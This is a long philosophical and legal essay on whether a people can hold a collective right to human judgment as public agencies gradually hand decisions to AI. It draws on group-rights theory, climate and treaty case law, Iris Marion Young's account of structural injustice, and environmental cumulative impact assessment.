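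People whom a system governs could also lose opportunities for moral choice. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, suggests that familiar legal systems are moving from law towards technological management, and asks whether human agency can flourish under it. A speed limit leaves a driver to decide whether to obey, but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes that choice. Most pedestrians would probably welcome the car, so an opportunity to choose well is not always worth keeping.

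Brownsword presents these conditions as neutral between moral views, which would answer the complaint that a state shouldn't impose a picture of the good life. Brownsword argues that people who reject the conditions can only put their case to regulators if the conditions are already in place. This shows that critics need the conditions now, but not that they must pass them on to their grandchildren. Brownsword accepts that the argument might be stronger with a further condition about sustaining the moral community in the long term.

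It is harder to say how much judging people must do. People practise moral choice every day when they settle their children's quarrels or decide whether to keep an awkward promise to a friend, so all 100 agencies could perhaps automate without endangering that practice. *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* considers whether new tools should only assist humans in governing or might replace them. Its one essential requirement is that the tools don't undermine the general conditions on which human communities depend, which could allow a great deal of replacement.

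Brownsword proposes international bodies to monitor how machine learning affects the conditions, and national commissions to help each society agree on the terms for using it. Unlike the authorities that enforce the GDPR and the AI Act, these institutions could consider all 100 agencies together. To object convincingly to the next agency's plans, they would need evidence about which abilities were at risk and how much practice people needed to keep them.

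## Whether peoples and groups can hold a right to human judgment

Even with that evidence, a commission could only advise the next agency to keep its human officers, unless automating would violate someone's right. Individual claimants have no such right to invoke if the agency decides their cases accurately and human review is available, but the people of the country might hold one collectively.

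The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as a right that a group holds as a group, rather than one that each member holds separately. A student has a right to use the university library only because she belongs to the university, but she holds that right as an individual. A nation's right to govern itself is a group right, because no citizen could exercise it alone.

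### Two accounts of group rights

The political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes two ways in which a group could hold a right. On the "collective" account, the members hold the right jointly because they share an interest, and the group has no moral standing apart from theirs. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough. The pedestrians don't need an organisation or even a sense of belonging together to hold this right.

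On the "corporate" account, the group itself holds the right, much as a person would. A football club remains the same club after all its players have changed, and its interests can conflict with those of a player it drops. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, think a group can hold rights in this way only if it can form aims and act on them through its own procedures, as a church or a state can but people waiting at a bus stop can't. Others require only that the group has interests of its own.

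Humankind fits neither account well. It has no procedure for making decisions, so it cannot count as an agent. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that, on the collective account, a group can hold rights only against outsiders, because otherwise its members would hold rights against themselves. Humankind has no human outsiders. The people of one country could more plausibly hold such a right against the state that governs them.

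### Why one person's interest is not enough

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. In an essay for Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), Raz considers goods such as living in a tolerant and cultured society. Everyone benefits from these goods, but they constrain what most people may do, and one person's interest can hardly justify that. Raz later set three conditions for a collective right: people's interests justify a duty, they have those interests in a public good as members of a group, and no single member's interest would justify the duty alone.

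The random sample of cases that would keep 500 judges in practice shows why it matters how many people share an interest. Suppose an officer spends four hours on each of the 80,000 sampled cases, at €40 an hour. The sample then costs €12.8 million a year. No single resident's interest in living among people who can judge would justify spending that much public money. But in a country of ten million people, the cost is €1.28 each, and their combined interest might well justify it.

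*Group rights and shared interests* objects that an interest doesn't become weightier because people share it. Adding up many small interests may show that the state has a duty, but the duty is then established before any right, and the right adds little. Raz's 1984 essay partly supports this objection because it suggests that governments have a duty to pursue collective goods even where no individual has a right to them. A legislature could therefore be obliged to keep human judges without anyone having a right to them.

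Calling it a right would still make a practical difference, because someone could then demand that the state perform the duty. But that also makes the right harder to establish. Preda (2024) quotes Raz's complaint that writers on human rights often show how valuable something is to the person who would have the right without showing why others must provide it. A case for human judgment has the same gap if it explains what a people would lose but not why claimants should accept slower or less accurate decisions.

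### Is judging something people do together?

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume gave a different reason for thinking that some rights belong only to groups. Some goods, such as a team game or a friendship, consist in taking part with others, so nobody can enjoy them alone the way one person can enjoy clean air. Réaume calls these "participatory goods" and argues that if anyone has a right to such a good, it must be a group.

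Jeremy Waldron makes a similar argument about the conviviality of a party, which he describes as primarily a property of the group. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, replies that the party's conviviality is good for the guests, not for the party. An individual guest could therefore have an interest strong enough to support a right, even if she can't enjoy the party without the others.

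A public debate about next year's budget and a jury's deliberations are plausibly participatory goods. Most of the judging in the invented country is different, because a claimant benefits from an officer's careful reading of her file without judging anything herself, just as she benefits from clean air. Réaume's argument could therefore support a group right to political debate, but it covers few of the million cases.

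Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, denies that only groups can hold rights to participatory goods. For example, a jazz trio's trumpeter might be tired and prefer to stay at home, but play because he owes it to the others, and the session might still be a success. Each of the others could have a right that he join in. Morauta calls this an "actualization right" because it is a right that the activity take place. A "conditional right" is only a right to take part if enough others choose to.

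In the contented society, everyone has a conditional right to human judgment. Mara may discuss the budget with anyone willing and vote as she thinks best, but hardly anyone else is interested. Only an actualization right would prevent the loss, and that right would oblige other people to judge.

Marmor thinks duties of this kind go too far when they require people to share a value, because choosing one's own values is part of being a free person. A duty to do something valuable is less objectionable. Jurors, for instance, must attend and deliberate, but they do not have to value juries. In most fields, a state could avoid imposing even this kind of duty by paying people who want to judge.

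Marmor does accept that people can have a right to a fair share of a common good once it exists. On this view, nobody has a right to the existence of political power, but citizens in a democracy have a right to an equal share of whatever power there is. That right would not protect the contented society, because if the AI effectively makes every political decision, the citizens' shares are still equal even though none of them has any power.

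### A candidate right

A right that did protect human judgment would have to go further. It could take this form:

1. *Holder.* Everyone living in the country, including children, holds the right jointly.
2. *Duty.* The state owes the duty, through its parliament, government and public agencies. Private citizens and companies do not.
3. *Content.* Humans must judge every law, every public budget and every proposal to delegate a kind of decision or take it back. They must also judge at least a tenth of the individual cases in each field.
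4. *Waiver.* No individual or agency can waive the right. Voters can suspend it by referendum for up to ten years at a time, as long as enough trained judges remain to reverse the decision.

The tenth is the share that would keep 500 judges practising, and a real law would need a figure based on evidence for each field. *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* distinguishes the actions needed to produce a shared good from surplus actions. A right to the necessary minimum is easier to defend, because each human decision beyond it may give a claimant a less accurate result while adding little to the country's ability to judge.

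If the 100 agencies count as one field, the first 91 could automate and humans would still judge 108,200 cases a year. The 92nd would reduce that number to 98,400 and breach the group's right, even if it treated its claimants just as the first agency did. Under a right to human review, the two agencies would be in the same position. But the 92nd could fairly object to paying for officers when the other 91 had used up the allowance, so the state would have to divide the human-judged cases or their cost among the agencies.

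### Majorities, dissenters and children

Suppose 80% of voters want to hand every public decision to AI permanently. Whether they may do so depends partly on what rights are for. Some philosophers think that having a right means controlling whether others perform a duty. If so, a people that can act through referendums should be able to release its government from the duty to provide human judgment. Raz's theory bases rights on interests, and agreeing to give up a right doesn't remove the interest behind it.

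In *Rights and Politics*, Raz gives the example of the right to vote. Citizens can't sell their votes or give up the right, because it protects the common good of living in a democracy as well as each voter's own interest. The same reasoning explains why a claimant who prefers the AI can't waive the candidate right to human judgment for everybody else. It is less clear that this reasoning stops a whole people from waiving the right. A voter who sells her vote damages something that belongs to others, but a unanimous people would be giving up only what belonged to its own members. The limit on waiver must therefore protect those who voted against the waiver or couldn't vote.

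Neither account of group rights helps the dissenting 20% much. On the corporate account, the people has decided, and the wishes of individual members no longer count. On the collective account, the dissenters still share an interest, but Raz thinks that whether a right exists, and how strong it is, depends partly on how many people share the interest. A fifth of the country might be enough to require the state to keep some human judges, but a few hundred people would not be. The ten-year limit at least gives dissenters another chance to persuade the majority.

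Other dissenters want less human judgment than the majority does. A claimant who would rather have the AI's decision may find that hers is among the tenth of cases that officers must judge. Will Kymlicka, who defends the rights of cultural minorities, is reluctant to let groups use their rights to restrict their own members. The AI could check the officer's conclusion, which would protect the claimant from many mistakes, but she would still have to wait for the officer. It would be hard to justify making her wait several weeks for an emergency payment so that the country keeps people who can judge.

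Children and people not yet born raise a different problem, because if the members of a group hold a right jointly, every birth and death changes who holds it. *Group rights and shared interests* considers this a serious defect, since a right that required every current cyclist's interest would vanish when one of them left town. The encyclopedia suggests that such changes may matter little in practice if the members' interests stay much the same.

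But in the contented society nobody seems to want human judgment any more. Raz could answer that people's interests can suffer without their noticing. He even holds that a person may be content with a life not worth having, but he calls this controversial and does not defend it in *Rights and Politics*. Without that claim, a right based on shared interests might lapse when people most needed it.

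The corporate account is more useful here because it avoids the non-identity problem that weakened Mara's complaint. The nation would have existed whatever her grandparents chose, so one could say their choice left it worse off. Yet Raz thinks a group's interests deserve protection only if protecting them serves individuals. Anyone who agrees must still explain which individuals are better off when a nation keeps its human judges.

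### When courts count the total

Courts have already found that many permitted acts can together violate rights. In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), the chief of the Blueberry River First Nations sued on behalf of the community's members over their rights to hunt, fish and trap under Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement with the Crown. For decades the province had authorised wells, roads, pipelines and logging on their land. By the trial, about 85% of the area in dispute lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

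The Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the province would breach the treaty if the community's rights were significantly diminished, rejecting the province's argument that the community must have no meaningful right left to exercise. The community did not have to show that any particular well or road had broken the treaty. The judge also found that the province's process for approving projects had no adequate means of dealing with their cumulative effects, and ordered the province to stop authorising activities that added to the breach. The province did not appeal, and a 2023 agreement with the community limited new disturbance by oil and gas companies to 750 hectares a year while the two sides prepared longer-term plans.

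This is the closest precedent for the candidate right. A group held the right, the combined effect of the permits breached it, and the remedy was a limit on future permits. However, the community had a written promise that its way of life would continue. It could also show what its members had lost, as animals had become scarcer and familiar places unusable. The people of the invented country have no treaty that guarantees them human officers, and most claimants have gained from the change.

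The European Court of Human Rights considered who may sue in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the four women's own complaints because they had not shown that they faced an especially intense risk and urgently needed individual protection. But it let the association proceed without requiring any of its members to pass that test, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

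An association of citizens could similarly challenge cumulative delegation without finding a claimant who had received a bad decision, but it would still need a right to rely on. The Swiss association represented people whose health and well-being were at risk, and it invoked a right that belongs to individuals. The judgment therefore concerns who can bring a case and does not recognise a new right of groups. The court also based its rule on the special features of climate change and continued to reject complaints brought only in the public interest.

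Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached almost the reverse result in *Neubauer*, its 2021 decision on the country's climate law. It held that individuals, many of them young, could bring the complaint but environmental associations could not. The law set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions up to 2030 and left the period after that largely open. Because only a limited amount could still be emitted, generous limits before 2030 would force drastic cuts afterwards. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions, so those cuts could restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that the law already threatened the complainants' own future freedom and told parliament to plan further ahead. Parliament then adopted stricter targets.

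*Neubauer* shows that individual rights can sometimes deal with a cumulative loss. The complainants did not have to challenge one power station or wait until 2031. The court also said that a person can be affected individually even if almost everyone else is affected in the same way. A young woman in the invented country could try to argue similarly that each agency that automates uses up part of a limited supply of trained judges, so that by the time she is 40 her generation will be unable to take decisions back from AI.

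Her case would be harder. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, so the court could predict that a later government would have to restrict people's freedom, whereas nothing would force a later government to restrict hers. She would lose an option she might never want to use. Also, nobody has estimated the number of judges as carefully as scientists have estimated the remaining emissions. The decision protected only people already alive, since the court held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights. Still, her claim would be much more useful than a right to have one decision reviewed, because it would concern the whole series of delegations.

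### Powers that workers already share

Workers have more experience than most people of controlling technology collectively. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, trace this to the works councils of 1920s Germany, elected bodies that represented a company's staff. Several western European countries set up similar ones after the Second World War, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees workers information and consultation. German law now goes beyond consultation on some questions. An employer can't introduce technology that monitors staff unless the works council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute.

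The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies this approach to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must tell workers' representatives how their automated systems monitor people and make decisions, and consult them before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. At least every two years, the platform must involve the representatives in evaluating the effects of its automated decisions. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

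The two-yearly evaluation comes closer to measuring cumulative delegation than a right to review does, because it covers the system's effects on the whole workforce. But consultation doesn't give workers' representatives a veto, and it covers only people in an employment relationship, so genuinely self-employed couriers have weaker collective rights. Representatives might also reasonably agree to let software allocate all the shifts if a platform offered higher pay in return.

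In the invented country, a works council at each agency would face the same limitation as a regulator that examines one system at a time. A national union that bargained with all 100 agencies at once could demand a minimum number of human officers. Its aim would be to defend its members' jobs, which is legitimate and would often preserve human judgment too. But human judgment could still be lost if the union settled for generous redundancy payments, or for guaranteed jobs in which officers approved whatever the AI recommended.

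Clifford and colleagues want to extend this kind of dialogue beyond the workplace. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as the beginning of a right for everyone to take part in decisions about automation. But under current law, each person uses the article's safeguards separately, and benefit claimants have no equivalent of a works council to represent them.

### Collective rights over data

*The Data Delusion* (Tisné, 2020) makes a more direct case for collective rights. Tisné compares data to carbon dioxide because other people's data, like their emissions, affects a person more than her own does. Someone who refuses to use social media gains little privacy if everyone around her has joined, because companies can infer what she is like from their data. On this comparison, requiring one victim to prove harm is like deciding a case about a whole country's emissions by their effects on one person.

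The proposed remedy, a "public interest data bill", would require companies and governments to publish assessments of how high-risk algorithms affect groups. It would also cover small changes that matter only in combination. Organisations as well as individuals could request information. The public would have a say before an algorithm came into use, and regulators could punish violations.

Tisné notes that people often don't know which group an algorithm has put them in. A group whose members can't identify one another can't act as an agent, but it could hold a right on the collective account, as the pedestrians do. The bill's main weakness as a response to cumulative delegation is its focus on harm and discrimination. If the assessments showed that all 100 agencies treated every group fairly and accurately, the bill would let the public object, but it contains no reason to stop accurate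 automation.

### Could self-determination cover it?

International law already recognises one group right that seems broad enough to cover human judgment, the right of self-determination. Article 1 of both 1966 UN human rights covenants says that all peoples have this right, and that by it they "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own development. A people that no longer makes any political judgments doesn't seem to determine much about its political status.

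The right to self-determination applies most clearly when outsiders have taken control. Suppose all 100 agencies rented their AI from a foreign company that could change how the AI weighed evidence without asking anyone in the country. The people could object that they no longer governed themselves. But the government could meet that objection by buying its own AI, which would not increase the number of cases humans judged.

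It fits less well when a people chooses to delegate, because that choice is an exercise of the right, as it is with collective self-government. The need to keep the choice reversible supports the candidate right's condition that enough trained judges remain. It doesn't support the requirement that humans judge a tenth of all cases if a smaller number could keep the choice reversible.

The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples is more specific, recognising their right to maintain and strengthen their own political and legal institutions. If a community's elders settle its disputes and the state replaces them with a national AI, the community can object that outsiders have taken over its way of judging, even if the AI's rulings are fairer. This objection does not apply when a majority automates its own courts, because no outsiders imposed the change.

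Peoples also have few places to bring such complaints. When the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, an indigenous community in Alberta, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about oil and gas development, the committee held that individuals could not use its procedure to claim a violation of self-determination. But in 1990 it found that Canada had violated a different article, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture. The committee reasoned that historical inequities and more recent developments together threatened the community's way of life.

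## Structural injustice and responsibility without a wrongdoer

People who complain of a violated right need someone to accuse. The Blueberry River community could accuse the province that had approved the wells and roads. In the invented country, every agency followed the rules and treated its claimants well, so a citizen who thinks something has gone wrong may find nobody to blame. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for situations like this. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after her death, sets it out most fully.

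Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer is turning her building into condominiums. Sandy spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she wants to live nearer the suburban mall where she works. The few apartments nearby are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings as a down payment on a car so that she can look farther away. After two months she finds a small apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, so she may become homeless.

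Nobody in the story has obviously wronged Sandy. An agent went out of his way to arrange viewings for her, large deposits are normal, and the developer is responding to professionals who want to live in the city centre. Young also denies that Sandy is to blame. She doesn't see Sandy as merely unlucky either, because a shortage of cheap housing is predictable where a city leaves housing largely to the market. Young calls the injustice structural because it results from the normal actions of many people, most of whom follow accepted rules.

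### Liability and shared responsibility

Courts usually ask who caused a harm and whether that person should be punished or pay compensation. Young calls this the liability model. A right to human review works similarly, because the reviewer looks for a mistake in one decision, though the reviewer does not have to blame anyone.

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, proposes a "social connection model" of structural injustice, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular part of the harm to what they did. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on more than blame for what they have done. They can fulfil it only by acting with others, since a single shopper who boycotts sweatshop clothes will not improve conditions in the factories.

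Under the liability model, normal conditions are also assumed to be acceptable, so a harm is a departure from them and the remedy restores them. Under Young's model, the normal conditions may themselves be unacceptable. A reviewer who checks one benefit decision takes for granted that AI makes nearly all the others, which is the condition a critic of cumulative delegation questions.

Young keeps the liability model for specific wrongs. A factory manager who has workers beaten deserves punishment, but the companies that sell the clothes still bear their share of responsibility after he is punished. Likewise, a regulator could fine an agency whose reviewers approved decisions without reading them, but the other 99 agencies would still have to consider the combined effect of what they were all doing.

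### Does cumulative delegation fit the definition?

According to Young, structural injustice exists when people's combined actions within institutions systematically threaten large categories of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their capacities. These actions must also enable others to dominate or give them abundant resources. Young's 2011 definition replaces abundant resources with a wide range of opportunities for these others to develop and use their capacities.

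The part about combined actions applies easily to the 100 agencies. Young observes that when people move to the suburbs expecting a better life, schools and shops follow them. The city neighbourhoods they leave lose resources, which makes the expectation more accurate. Similarly, agencies that expect AI to outperform officers could stop training officers, who would then perform worse.

Deprivation of means also applies, at least for some people. Beginners lose the cases on which they would develop judgment, and officers lose those on which they would exercise it. The definition requires only a threat, so the injustice could begin long before human judgment disappeared. When half the agencies had automated, 2,550 people would still be practicing, but someone hoping to become an officer would already have fewer places to learn.

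It is less clear that people who never wanted to be officers are deprived of anything. In the 2003 lecture, Young describes the relevant capacities as those for living a good life as people define it for themselves. Mara, who grew up in the contented society, does not think a good life includes judging benefit claims. A critic could reply that she needs judgment to decide what a good life is. That reply would be strong if she had lost the ability to judge altogether, but she still chooses her own friends and hobbies.

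The requirement that others gain is the hardest to meet. If everyone loses the chance to judge, no group has kept opportunities that another group lost. Claimants gain more accurate decisions, but they are largely the same people who lost the chance to judge. The change then looks like a trade, perhaps a bad one, and Young's definition does not cover it.

Suppose instead that 200 people at the company that supplies the AI decide how it weighs evidence in all million cases. That is 5,000 cases per employee, compared with the 200 a year that each officer used to judge. These employees don't judge individual cases, but they keep thinking about what counts as hardship or a reasonable excuse, and their conclusions affect the whole country. Everyone else has fewer opportunities to do such work. This case fits the definition well, and if nobody checks the company's power, there is also a threat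 of domination.

The theory therefore supports a narrower version of premise 4, the premise that it is objectionable for humans to judge almost nothing even if no claimant fares badly. It can explain what is wrong when a few people keep the work of judging and the rest lose it. Someone who objects to a society in which nobody judges, not even the AI's owners, needs another argument. They could still borrow Young's account of shared responsibility, since her reasons for looking forward and acting together also apply to harms that are not unjust. But she bases that responsibility on the fair treatment that people who cooperate can expect from each other, and a loss that falls on everyone equally may not be unfair.

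### Applications to AI

Several writers have applied Young's theory to AI, mostly to unequal outcomes. Himmelreich and Lim (2022), in *AI and Structural Injustice*, recommend it as a basis for governing AI. They open their chapter with a case of racial bias and argue that the concept of structural injustice can help people identify such biases and perhaps even anticipate them. Kasirzadeh argues that research on algorithmic fairness has not accounted for structural injustice.

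*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, which uses health care as its main example, treats AI bias as a structural injustice that arises when AI interacts with other social conditions in ways that worsen existing inequalities. A hospital could therefore add to the burdens of patients who are already badly off by using an AI that nobody designed to discriminate.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) draws on Young to discuss who should address injustice in the global economy, and assigns more responsibility to those with more power. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies her theory to benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and finds several forms of oppression in how people produce and use them.

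Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* comes closer to addressing the loss of judgment. Buddeberg argues that people share a responsibility to examine whether AI is developed and used justly, and to examine the norms that guide this examination. A society could hardly do this if its members had stopped weighing reasons for themselves. But the argument is about how people should reflect on AI, and it doesn't imply that they must keep making any particular share of decisions.

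### Who should do what

Young's book gives four considerations for deciding what each participant should do. *Power* is influence over the process. *Privilege* is the benefit someone gets from it, which often makes it easier for them to change without serious hardship. *Interest* is what someone stands to gain from keeping or changing the process. *Collective ability* is the capacity to act with others, for instance through an existing organisation.

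Young leaves people considerable freedom in how they meet their responsibilities, so the duties below are only one possible assignment for the invented country.

| Participant | Main considerations | One concrete duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Power over the product and privilege from its sales | Include a setting that hides the AI's answer until an officer has decided the case |
| Ministry | Power over budgets | Keep the national training college for officers open |
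| Officers' professional body | Interest in keeping the skill and collective ability to set standards | Test members regularly on cases without AI |
| Ordinary user | Privilege from faster decisions, with little power alone | Join a public campaign to fund the college |

These duties depend on one another. An agency without officers cannot use the developer's setting, and the professional body will have few people to test if the college closes. The user's duty is the lightest because she can do little. If she refused to let the AI decide her claim, she would add one case to the 20,000 that humans judge, whereas a campaign with thousands of members might save the college.

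The considerations can also conflict. The developer has great power but earns more if agencies use fewer officers. Young noticed that the people best able to change a structure often have the most to gain from preserving it, and concluded that the less powerful must put pressure on them. She expected victims to take a leading part because they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best. In the invented country, displaced officers fit that description, but most claimants are satisfied and have little reason to join them.

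People can do some of this work in their ordinary jobs. *Structural Responsibility* criticises the assumption that only action from outside a structure can transform it. An official who buys software for the ministry could require the developer's setting in every contract, which might achieve more than a protest outside the building.

### If everyone is responsible

Young anticipated the objection that her theory makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Most people take part in many processes that harm others, and nobody has time to reform them all. She answers that people should give priority to the gravest injustices and to those they can most easily influence. By this standard, preserving human judgment may be a lower priority. A citizen with one free evening a week could reasonably decide that Sandy's housing matters more than the training of benefits officers.

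The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to separating responsibility from guilt. In her foreword to Young's book, quoted in Smyth's *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (2021), she argues that someone who has a responsibility and lets the time for action pass is guilty of neglecting it. Suppose the ministry could have saved the training college last year but let it close. If, under Young's theory, we can only ask the ministry to do better from now on, it is hard to see how it was ever obliged to save the college. The difficulty is greater when millions of people share a responsibility, because each can wait for the others.

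Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, add that people have less reason to act now if they expect that no one will hold their past failures against them later. They also think Young's theory can distribute burdens unfairly. For example, 90 agencies might dismiss their officers to save money while ten keep theirs. If the country later wanted more human judges, the ten would be best able to train them, so the agencies that behaved responsibly would have to do most of the work. Young's idea of privilege partly answers this objection, because the 90 would have benefited from lower costs and could pay for the training.

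Young's main reply to Nussbaum would probably be that people who do too little deserve criticism but not blame. Smyth doubts that this distinction holds in practice, because people express blame and criticism in much the same way and both provoke the same feelings. Young worried about those feelings because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse someone else, which makes it harder to work together. Barry and Ferracioli respond by citing the campaign against sweatshops, in which blaming companies such as Nike seems to have helped mobilise ordinary shoppers.

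Smyth lists excuses that Young expected people to make, and the head of an agency could use all of them. She could say that her budget left her no choice, that one agency makes no difference, that she owes her attention to the claimants in front of her, or that training officers is somebody else's job. Each excuse contains some truth, and the last might even be correct, since the ministry is better placed to run a college.

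A better reply to Nussbaum combines the two models. Citizens and officials could act on their shared responsibility by getting a law passed that requires the ministry to fund the college. The ministry would then have a specific duty, and a court could hold it liable for failing to perform it. This fits Young's view that state institutions are often the most effective means of changing a structure. But until such a law exists, the weakness Nussbaum identified remains.

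### When someone could have stopped it

Another criticism is that Young's theory obscures the role of powerful people by grouping them with all the other participants. Young had borrowed from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that social structures exist only in what people do. McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, replies that Sandy's landlord has power over her before either of them does anything, because the law protects his ownership of the building. He also has an interest in making money from it. Sandy would benefit from stronger rights for tenants, but her immediate need to look like an attractive tenant discourages her from campaigning for them.

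McKeown distinguishes three types of structural injustice. It is pure if it results from many separate activities and no one intends it or could prevent it alone. It is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown classes homelessness as avoidable. Barry and Ferracioli likewise trace Sandy's situation largely to political leaders, who decide how much to invest in social housing and whether investors may leave homes empty.

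The same 100 adoptions could produce any of the three types of injustice. The injustice would be pure if the agencies automated separately and no institution could have coordinated them. It would be avoidable if the ministry knew that the officers' college was about to close and could afford to save it. It would be deliberate if the AI's supplier lobbied for the closure so that agencies could never do without its product. *The Benchmark Trap* classifies the injustices of AI benchmarking as avoidable.

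McKeown's categories change how one divides responsibility. She holds that powerful agents who deliberately maintain an unjust structure, or who could change it, have a moral responsibility to change it. In *How to end the culture wars* (The Irish Times, 2024), she also argues that it is wrong to blame ordinary people for structural injustices. In the invented country, this would put most of the responsibility on the ministry and the supplier, and much less on a claimant who likes getting her answer in a minute.

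Young could fairly reply that she made power one of her four considerations, wanted banks that discriminate to be blamed and punished, and urged citizens to criticise powerful agents who encourage or allow injustices. She and McKeown differ partly in emphasis. But Young's account of Sandy does make the housing shortage look like something nobody chose, and McKeown is right that this can discourage people from asking who had the power to prevent it.

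McKeown's categories are not always easy to apply. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, argues that she doesn't define injustice or sufficiently analyse intention, on which the deliberate type depends. For example, the supplier might advertise its AI as a way to employ fewer officers. It wants sales and may not care whether anyone can still judge a claim. It is unclear whether the supplier would be deliberately maintaining the loss of human judgment or merely failing to prevent it.

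An extended version of the liability model might avoid this problem. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, argue that someone can be liable for contributing to a harm they did not intend if they could reasonably have foreseen it and avoided contributing without much sacrifice. They can be liable even if the harm would have happened without them. If ten people push a rock onto a car and five could have done it, all ten can owe compensation.

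By that standard, an agency could not escape its share of the cost of a new college just because the other 99 would have automated anyway. It could still object that keeping its officers would have been expensive, or that it could not have foreseen the closure. Barry and Macdonald answer the second objection in part by suggesting that people may be responsible for finding out the consequences of what they do together. The ministry could less easily plead ignorance than any single agency, because it could ask all 100 for their plans before any switched.

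## Cumulative impact assessment as a model from environmental law

Environmental regulators use cumulative impact assessments to judge a project's effects together with those of all other past, present and foreseeable projects. A ministry that asked all 100 agencies for their plans before any of them switched to AI would have begun such an assessment.

Cumulative impact assessments are needed because one project often does little damage by itself. A lake may absorb the fertiliser that runs off one farm but turn green when fifty farms drain into it. The damage can take years to appear, and most of the people affected lose too little to sue. Smuha points out that environmental law therefore stopped relying only on individuals who are able and willing to go to court, and often aims to prevent harm.

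In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1976 the Supreme Court said in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* that an agency considering several related coal proposals for one region must study their effects together. As Paterson explains in *After Cumulative Effects* (2026), federal regulations required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. That rule dates from 1978. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, first adopted in 1985, now requires developers to describe how a project's effects combine with those of existing or approved projects. This list is narrower because it leaves out projects that are likely but not yet approved.

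### From a lake to a country's decisions

Suppose a council wants to protect the trout in a lake. The water contains 14 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, and biologists think the trout will start to die above 20. Five farms apply for permits, and each would add 2 micrograms. One farm alone would bring the lake to 16, so an assessor who looked at each application separately could approve all five, but together they would bring it to 24. The council could approve only three farms, or approve all five if each cut its runoff by 40%.

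The same steps can apply to delegation:

| Step | The lake | Delegating decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to protect | Trout | People's ability to judge cases and take decisions back |
| Fix a baseline | 14 micrograms of phosphorus | The cases humans judged in the year before the first agency adopted AI |
| Set boundaries | The whole area that drains into the lake, for 20 years | All public agencies, for long enough that today's officers will retire |
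| List other projects | Farms that exist or have applied | AI systems in use, contracts under negotiation and plans in agency budgets |
| Add the effects | Phosphorus from every source | Cases moved to AI, officers lost and training places closed |
| Compare with a threshold | 20 micrograms | A maximum share of cases for AI, or a minimum number of able judges |
| Refuse or mitigate | Fewer farms, or less runoff from each | Refuse the next agency, or make it pay for officers' practice |

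What a government chooses to protect affects every later step. A government that only wants competent reviewers needs a few hundred people who judge regularly. If it wants citizens to govern themselves, it should focus mainly on laws and budgets, and the number of benefit claims that humans judge hardly matters.

An assessment with broad boundaries can also miss the loss of human judgment in a particular field. Humans might judge half of all cases nationally, for example, but no asylum claims. An assessor would therefore need figures for each field as well as a national total.

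Smuha acknowledges that damage to an abstract interest is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking such interests down into concrete elements, as existing indices of the rule of law do. For human judgment, a government could start with three measures:

- *The share of each class of decisions that humans judge.* Agencies can take this from their case records, but a record shows only who signed. Auditors could add test files with deliberate errors to find out whether officers read what they approve.
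- *The number of people able to judge unaided.* Officers could decide a set of old cases without AI while experienced colleagues graded their reasoning.
- *The time needed to resume human operation.* An agency could switch off its AI for two weeks, as a company might test its backup generators, and work out from the backlog how long a full return would take. Claimants would wait longer during the test, so it should involve one office at a time and leave out urgent cases.

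### A ceiling for the 100 agencies

Suppose a law requires special approval for any project that moves more than 5% of a country's decisions to AI. If each of 100 agencies moves 1%, none needs special approval, and AI ends up making the first decision in every case. Now suppose the law also caps the total across all agencies at 60%. The first 60 projects are allowed and the 61st is refused, even though it is no different from the others.

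The result depends on whether cases that a human later reviews on request count as AI decisions, as they do in these percentages. If the law counted them as human decisions, AI's share would be 59.8% with 61 agencies, and the 62nd application would be the first to fail.

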